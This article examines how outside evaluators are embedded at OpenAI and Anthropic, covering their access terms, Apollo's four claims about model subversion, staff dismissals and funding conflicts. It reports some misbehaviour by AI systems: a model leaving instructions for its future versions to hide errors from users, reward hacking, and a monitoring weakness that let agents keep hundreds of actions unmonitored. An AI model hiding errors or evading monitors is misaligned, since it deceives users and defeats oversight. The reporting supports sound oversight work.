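| Excluded subjects | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods | Any further material that OpenAI declines to supply |
| Funding | Anthropic supplies laptops and offices; payment not reported | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; payment not reported | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace |
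| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce can say whether this affected its conclusions |

Slack is the messaging tool that OpenAI's employees use among themselves, much like the one in which Boeing's staff mentioned opening the door plug.

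### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned with their developers' intentions and under their control. Such attempts are plausible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to findings OpenAI published earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that told its future versions to hide errors from the user.

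The evaluators will test four claims, which thezvi quotes:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

For the first claim, Apollo can examine reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available written reasoning, and question checkpoints from different stages of training. If the rewards favoured hiding mistakes, the evaluators should be able to see that behaviour become more common from one checkpoint to the next. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims.

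The third claim is probably the hardest to support, because a single clear case would refute it and no practical number of clean records would prove it. If evaluators read *n* random records and find no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose they check 100,000 of 50 million records of internal use (both numbers are invented) and find nothing. The true rate could still be three in 100,000, or 1,500 attempts across all 50 million records.

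Even that calculation assumes the evaluators recognise subversion when they read it, so the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its written reasoning, finding nothing in the records would be much less reassuring. Apollo will have to judge detectability first, or at least report the two results together.

### Approved interviewees and attestation

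OpenAI chooses the list of employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the list approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to add people.

Under a further rule, Apollo can't publish a claim from these conversations on the speaker's word alone. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a grader rewarded a model for concealing failed tests. Apollo must either confirm this independently, for example by finding the grader's code and the affected runs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

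The rule is useful because an engineer can be mistaken or know only part of the story. An evaluator who learned from a conversation where to look could often find the evidence in the records, and then the rule would be a small obstacle. But it works badly for facts that nobody wrote down, such as why a manager let a test continue after a warning. Asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked, and with a short list of approved interviewees, the company might easily guess who.

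OpenAI may withhold records on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold them, or request redactions, merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo would rarely be able to tell which kind of reason was behind a refusal, but it can describe what it asked for and did not get. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

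### METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, read the model's attempts at tasks and examine the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within that run and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests missed. Assessing the largest run is better than letting OpenAI pick one, because OpenAI could pick a run with little misbehaviour. But METR would miss misbehaviour that arose in a smaller run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR's proposal for such assessments. The two have also agreed in principle on another review of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

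Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests, including those for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). It will judge whether the tests are good enough and cover the right behaviours. It can use some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

However, results from an internal-only model may not appear in the public report, which is a serious gap because a company's most capable model may well be one it has not released. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn of a danger that the public would not hear about. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access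 and lasting about eight weeks.

Goodfire has a different role, as it specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's software to follow training runs as they happen, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. In principle, this could reveal changes in a model that its written reasoning does not show. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them.

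This makes Goodfire more like the mudloggers on the Deepwater Horizon, who monitored the well for BP, than like an independent inspector. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may do more for safety than a critical report would, since the people who receive the findings can change the training the same week, but it isn't oversight in the sense that Amodei and Altman promised.

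### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes all three as involved in that investigation.

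OpenAI says the three broke its rules. On 1 October it told AFP that an internal investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. A week later, a research executive wrote in a memo to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

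The researchers published a letter on 8 October. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outside parties. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about new OpenAI models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They said Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

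These accounts may partly describe the same acts. OpenAI reportedly accused the three of sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and working with such organisations was part of their job, so the dispute may be about what they were allowed to share. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared.

Approved interviewees now know that three colleagues who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs over information. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified in dismissing them, a cautious employee may tell evaluators less than the rules allow. Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would help, and the attestation procedure could be a starting point for them. The three researchers asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning embedded evaluation, and OpenAI went ahead with the agreements five weeks later.

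### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says in its announcement that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is stronger evidence of limited access than any outside criticism, because Transluce knows the terms of its contract and wants the project to succeed.

Critics have made the same complaint more sharply. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Staff, in her view, are the people who tell evaluators what they are missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each organisation. (The magazine's parent organisation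 has sued OpenAI.)

thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but points out that none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. That may be the most important omission, because evaluators whose assignment covers only the models have no reason to ask how staff responded to a warning.

OpenAI replies that this is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson added that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. The reply has some merit, because the terms have improved since July and Transluce has a follow-up planned.

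On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo could at least announce the limits while the work was under way, which the two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitors in July probably could not have done.

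The main complaint about Anthropic's arrangement has been that it has too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that employee-level access will give the evaluators as many documents as employees get, and that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up. Anthropic's own comparison with banks supports him, since the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the largest banking groups. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security praised the arrangement as exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for.

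Krell is probably right that six people can't give general assurance about a company of Anthropic's size. They could still investigate a few questions thoroughly, and with broad access they can choose those questions after seeing what is there. A larger team limited to questions agreed beforehand might well find less.

### Who pays the evaluators, and where they work next

In August 2026 METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. AI companies also give it free access to their models and free computing for its research. Because its funders are outside these companies, METR could survive financially if Anthropic took offence at a report, though it would still lose access to Anthropic's models.

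The donors' independence is also disputed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies fund the charities that support many of the Forum's members. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the members. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies, and expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their stakes to charities and some former employees have sold their shares. Bak-Coleman thinks these answers miss the point because the public has to be able to trust the structure without investigating each person in it.

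AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, is meant to address conflicts of interest. Its test is whether any evaluator works for the company under review, or a direct competitor, at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier years too, and one leading journal asks about the previous 48 months.

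This gap appeared in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody involved worked there at the time. METR disclosed the talks in the report. The Forum's standard did not require the evaluator to step aside.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it partly owns a company that is studying the inner workings of models made by its main rival, OpenAI. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement anyway, presumably because it wanted Goodfire's expertise.

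Evaluators with no such ties would be hard to find, because most people who know how to examine a large training run have worked for a company that does them. The FAA relies on Boeing's engineers for a similar reason. Longer disclosure periods and a waiting period before an evaluator takes a job with the company would still be easy improvements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Neither measure addresses an evaluator's hope that the company will invite them back, an incentive that Bak-Coleman thinks the standard can't address.

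### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed at the end of September. The one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding", includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Reuters reports that it leaves open how the evaluations should be done.

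UA.News lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as having agreed to independent evaluations. The accord does not appear to require any of them to host evaluators on site, so a company could presumably meet the commitment either by embedding evaluators or by having an outside firm review documents remotely.

OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro. METR's planned review of OpenAI's monitoring would fit that description well. Apollo's work fits it less closely, because most of its four claims are about how models behave.

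### What the evaluators have published

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since its placement began. The first, on 20 October, covers the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, on 5 November, covers the risks of automating AI research. The placement may have contributed little to either, since METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, a year before its staff got their laptops, and the first review appeared only five days after the announcement. Neither is clearly the report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices that the placement is meant to produce.

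None of the four organisations at OpenAI appears to have published findings from its new assignment by early December. Transluce had barely started its six weeks. METR and Redwood published a summary of the monitoring test in October, but it covers work that ended in August under the older, stricter terms. The test identified several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.
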